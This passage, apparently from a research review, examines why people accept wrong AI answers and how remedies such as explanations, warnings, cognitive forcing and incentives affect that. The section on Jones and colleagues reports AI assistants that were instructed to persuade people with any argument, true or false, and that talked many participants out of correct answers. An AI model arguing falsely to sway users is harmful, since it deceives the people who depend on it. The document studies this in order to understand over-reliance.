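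*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the prediction task directly with the real one. Both experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In one, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict, and in the other, 102 judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and explanations. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

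| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's verdict** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team that ran only the prediction task would have found the two explanations equally effective and chosen to show similar meals because people liked them. If it had instead given people the real task but relied only on a questionnaire, it would have chosen to list ingredients, even though people caught fewer errors that way. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so the difference appeared only when results were split by whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues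 repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people doing the real task can ignore it. Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. When 11 people judged the meals while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the similar meals, as people did in the prediction task. Think-aloud sessions are a good way to find out why a tool confuses people, but not to estimate how often people will catch errors in ordinary use.

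### Planted errors, rare errors and sample size

Seven of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a simulated AI, so the researchers could choose where it made mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues made their simulated AI err on 6 of 24 meals, always at the same points in the sequence. Every participant therefore saw errors equally often and equally early, and the researchers knew exactly which errors there were to catch. Lim and colleagues planted errors in GPT-5's correct reasoning for the same reason.

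Planted errors, such as the meal-judging AI mistaking apples for avocados, may be easier to spot than errors a model makes on its own. Shi and colleagues used errors the models had made themselves. A hospital can do the same by collecting heartbeats that its program has mislabelled, and plant only dangerous types of error that have not yet occurred.

The number of wrong answers in the study limits how precisely it can measure *q*₀. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two tools at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

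7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

judgements of wrong answers, where *a* and *b* are the *q*₀ values of the two tools. For 0.30 and 0.50 this is about 90 judgements, and for 0.30 and 0.40 it is about 350. If the model is wrong on 40% of cases, collecting 90 takes 225 judgements per group. If it is wrong on 1%, it takes 9,000.

The formula treats all judgements as independent, but careful people tend to catch more errors than careless ones. Multiplying the formula's result by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* corrects for this, where *m* is the number of wrong answers each person sees and *r* is the correlation between one person's judgements. If each person sees eight wrong answers and the correlation is 0.1, the number of judgements needed per group rises from 90 to 153, which requires 20 people. The puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues also had 20 people per group, but each saw only four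 wrong answers, so each group supplied only 80 judgements. People should also see different wrong answers where possible, because a result based on the same eight may not hold for others.

Most studies keep their samples to a manageable size by including far more errors than users would normally meet. This probably makes people look better at catching errors than they would be in normal use. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on a highly accurate system and under-relied on a less accurate one. A physician who has just seen the program fail on two beats out of five will be more suspicious of its next result than a colleague who has seen it succeed all week.

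The hospital could therefore run a second, smaller test with a realistic error rate. Each physician judges 50 beats, and the program is wrong on one, chosen at random from the last ten. Ninety physicians per group would be enough to tell a *q*₀ of 0.30 from one of 0.50, with no correction for correlated judgements, since each physician judges only one wrong answer. If the hospital can't recruit that many, it should at least treat the *q*₀ from the error-rich study as an optimistic estimate.

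Mistakes in the reference answers also matter more when the model rarely errs. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the reference answers are wrong on 20 others. The study will then count 40 errors by the model, half of them false. If users' true *q*₁ is 0.90 and their true *q*₀ is 0.50, they will judge 10 of the 20 real errors correctly. On the other 20, they will agree with the model 18 times, and the study will wrongly mark those judgments as mistakes and count only the other two as correct. The measured *q*₀ is therefore 12 out of 40, or 0.30, which makes the tool look much worse than it is. Faulty labels explained most of the supposed errors that Agarwal and colleagues checked, so specialists should re-examine every apparent error before the study begins.

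## Why users accept wrong answers, and what reduces it

A developer can learn from a low *q*₀ that users miss the model's errors, but not why. Some users never consider whether an answer is right, while others check a wrong answer and become more convinced of it. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other, and several remedies make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

### An answer is already there

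Saying "I don't know" is often what prompts a physician to order another test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people still say it when an AI offers an answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

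People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also measured accuracy, and half of the participants in each earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The AI's answer appeared automatically in the last experiment, but people had to ask for it in the others.

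| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

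In the fourth experiment, people with no money at stake answered 40% of the questions wrong without AI and 87% wrong with it. In the third experiment, average confidence rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects could reasonably expect a better answer than their own guess, and that choice might be defensible by Fok and Weld's standard, which grades the strategy. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, since some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. The loss of accuracy partly reflects a weak model, because several newer models often answered most of these questions correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying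 "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

### Checking that only confirms

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes, and to give it more weight. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues studied people who had plenty of time to check an AI's answers. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants gave their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

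After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped somewhat, but their final accuracy was only 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer without reading it. Each participant spent about 16 hours on the research.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Their accuracy was 73%, and in the first of the study's two waves they did significantly worse than people without the list. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help.

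Confirmation bias may not have been the cause. The questions GPT-4 gets wrong may also be ones that non-experts get wrong even when they search without bias. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, scored 73%. To isolate the bias, a study would have to take the questions the AI got wrong and compare people who had seen its answers with people who hadn't, and ten people are too few for that.

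Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data behind Bowman and colleagues' positive results with an unreliable chatbot. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. If cross-examining the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have helped. A simpler explanation for the positive results on these questions is that participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy will become less useful as models become able to answer nearly every question their users can. The explanation does not account for participants' success on questions about a long story, which called for different skills.

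### Reasons that sound good

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports an experiment in which explanations increased reliance but not accuracy. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

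Neutral explanations produced the only clearly significant increase in reliance, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. The extreme explanations mainly slowed people down. An ordinary paragraph of reasons was apparently enough to get people to accept an answer, so a developer can't solve the problem by telling a model not to oversell its answers. The explanations increased reliance even though participants learned the correct answer after every case.

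About 31% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read either persuasive explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Errors that nobody points out

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn to doubt a model that keeps getting things wrong, but only if someone tells them about the errors. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed four of the questions with an AI assistant that was right every time, half the time or never. In a fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often it persuaded them.

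| Experiment | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First: participants learned the correct answer each time | 95% | 61% |
| Second: participants did not learn it | 90% | 89% |
| Third: participants learned it | 67% | 21% |
| Third: participants did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the last question, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time. In the third experiment, participants had answered the last question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. When participants received no feedback, the assistant still talked 48% of them out of their correct answer, even though it had already been wrong four times.

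The 67% figure may be more worrying because it shows that a good record can lead people to accept errors. After seeing an assistant give four right answers, two-thirds of participants accepted its wrong answer to a question they had been almost certain about. A model that is usually right builds up the same kind of record in ordinary use.

These assistants were told to persuade people by any argument, true or false, so an ordinary chatbot may persuade them less often. A hint with no reasons persuaded participants far less often, in 6% to 25% of cases in the third experiment. Participants were also somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, when participants were confident of their own answer, the assistant persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

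Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and their reliance fell only when they learned of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build gradually. In a fourth experiment, AI advisers won 83% of conversations and human advisers won 65%, and a good record helped only the AI advisers. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', which may be part of the reason.

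### Professionals

Most of these participants were students or online workers. Studies of professionals are not much more reassuring, even though professionals know more and have more reason to be careful.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, tested doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases of patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. A standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by about nine points with them. The researchers concluded that the explanations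 had not protected the clinicians from the biased model's errors.

The fault was visible in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Such implausible reasons should have been a good warning, like the highlighted spot outside the lung in the earlier example, but in this study they mostly failed to alert clinicians. Clinicians may not have looked closely at the images, or may not have known that a highlight in the wrong place was a reason to doubt the prediction.

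*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested three kinds of AI support for nurses who monitor patients remotely: a predicted chance of an emergency, notes on the relevant data, and both together. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, so the results apply more to trainees than to experienced staff. Each participant saw the vital signs and laboratory results of ten patients and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10.

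Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. The notes accompanying the predictions made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Designers could try making the bar less prominent or showing it after the data, though the study tested neither change.

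Teachers had an easier check to make in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's five answers, a list of which were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had, and asked them all for their own grade.

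When teachers saw a grade that was too low, their own grades missed the fair one by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. In the paper's regression, the difference is 0.3 points, or 22%, the figure the press reported. When the grade was too high, the label made no significant difference. The 1.4-point error is the larger problem, because teachers only had to count the right answers, and a colleague's mistaken grade still moved theirs almost halfway towards it.

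Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect on harsh grades to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague on average. Teachers seem to have relied on the AI more than on the colleague despite trusting it less.

A good model's prediction can improve experts' accuracy even without an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

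### When people reject good advice

People also lose accuracy by doubting a model that is right. In an earlier experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 participants each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants' final answers were 71% correct, significantly below the model's 75%.

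The published figures allow an estimate of how participants lost the four points. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers (*q*₀ = 37.5%), a respectable rate for people who knew little about the subjects. But they also gave wrong answers to about 103 of the 576 questions the model had got right, more than they had corrected.

Some of those rejections occurred because the model did not always repeat its original answer in conversation. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had argued for the right option. A user who gets different answers from one conversation to the next has some reason for doubt, even when the first answer was right.

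Confident people are particularly hard to correct. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants were about 90% sure of their answers before the last conversation. When they were wrong and the adviser was right, they rejected the correct answer 22% of the time if it came from an AI and 35% if it came from a person. A review of older research on human advice, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, also found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

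Professionals can also give an AI too little weight, as the radiologists did with one that was more accurate than most of them. A hospital that notices only the AI errors its staff miss, and responds by urging more scepticism, could therefore make their decisions worse.

### Making people think first

In the Theta experiment, links to sources helped users both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. Other remedies should also be judged on both kinds of answer, and few have helped with both.

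One approach is to interrupt the habit of accepting an answer immediately. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called such interruptions cognitive forcing and tested three of them with 199 people. Participants either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, people rated the most effective designs lowest, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

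Later experiments suggest that two of these versions, answering first and having to request the AI's answer, offer limited protection. Participants in the studies by Jones and colleagues always answered first, and many still abandoned confident, correct answers. Having to request the AI's answer helps little if people nearly always do so. In the fourth experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, with no money at stake, people requested it for 5.3 of the six questions on average. They got 11% right, compared with 7% in the next experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

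Asking users to decide before they see the model's answer takes time on every case, even when the model is right. It also gives them an answer to defend, which could make them more likely to reject good advice. A team could limit these drawbacks by asking for a first answer only when the model's calibrated confidence is low, but this wouldn't help users catch the errors it makes with high confidence.

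### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed removing the recommendation. In this approach, called evaluative AI, a physician chooses which diagnoses to consider and the system presents evidence for and against each. The physician has to weigh the evidence because the system gives no verdict to accept. This suits the way many experts already work, but it takes longer, and people lose the accuracy they would gain by following a good model.

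The closest tests gave people arguments for both sides. In the GPT-3.5 experiment in *Confirmation bias*, half of the participants read the model's argument for each option before they talked to it. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy (73% versus 69%) was not significant in the planned analysis. They also moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift would have taken someone from 50% confidence in that answer to 74%, compared with 83% without the arguments.

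Participants showed that caution with right answers as well as wrong ones, but the researchers saw no matching drop in accuracy when the model was right. Si and colleagues did see such a drop with ChatGPT's opposing arguments, which lowered reliance whether the model was right or wrong. Neither experiment fully tests Miller's idea, because the arguments came ready-made and participants in the first could ask the model which option was correct.

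### Warnings and practice with errors

Warning users takes much less effort. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify tissue samples for an invented disease with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first of three experiments, some of the 175 participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others read that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but people who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they later worked without it.

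A general warning about errors and bias also reduced this carry-over in the second experiment. In the third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI. Participants only had to see which of two colours covered more of the sample, so the task was easy and they had little to lose by ignoring the AI. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much a warning reduces accuracy when the AI's advice is valuable. Vicente and Matute cite other research in which information about an AI's performance made people less likely to accept its recommendations, whether the wording stressed errors or successes. This suggests that warnings may lower reliance in general.

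Letting people experience a model's errors has a stronger effect but the same weakness. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback cut the success of the always-wrong assistant from 48% to 21%. But participants had learned to distrust the assistant rather than to recognise bad arguments. The averages from the first experiment imply that, after four errors, people's confidence moved roughly 35 points towards the assistant's advice when it was wrong and less than 10 when it was right. Only 36 people contributed to this comparison, so the exact figures are unreliable, but there is no sign that experiencing errors made people better at telling good advice from bad.

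Better training would show users which cases a model gets wrong. A physician who has practised on 20 mislabelled fusion beats might learn to check that kind of beat and still accept the program's other labels. None of these experiments tested such training. The researchers who ran the grading experiment are developing a course for teachers. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou argues that the course must show people how and when their judgement is likely to fail. Younger teachers and those confident with technology were the most likely to leave the AI's harsh grades unchanged, so general familiarity with AI does not replace this training.

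### Incentives and accountability

Paying people for accuracy had a modest effect on the film questions. Those with access to the AI asked for its answer less often and got more questions right, but they were still far less accurate than people without access. In the fourth experiment, anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question, but under the payment rule people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question and those without it lost about half a cent.

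This remedy also worked by reducing use of the AI, with the average number of requests falling from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Because the AI was almost always wrong, skipping a request was likely to help. With a model that is usually right, the same reward might do harm, unless it led people to check answers more carefully instead of avoiding them. Larger bonuses did reduce over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, but there people could tell whether an answer was right by looking carefully at the path.

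Incentives help less when checking is difficult. A possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference in the GPT-3.5 experiment. In the second wave of the research experiment, participants earned $15 for each correct answer and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. They did not know enough to recognise the evidence that those answers were wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to make an error by following an automated aid. The aids of that period did not come with fluent written arguments for their recommendations, so the effect may be weaker with a chatbot. Accountability can also encourage physicians to accept wrong labels if a hospital investigates only the cases in which they overruled the program. Reviewing a random sample of accepted labels as well would give physicians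 a reason to check them and would provide feedback that users otherwise seldom get.
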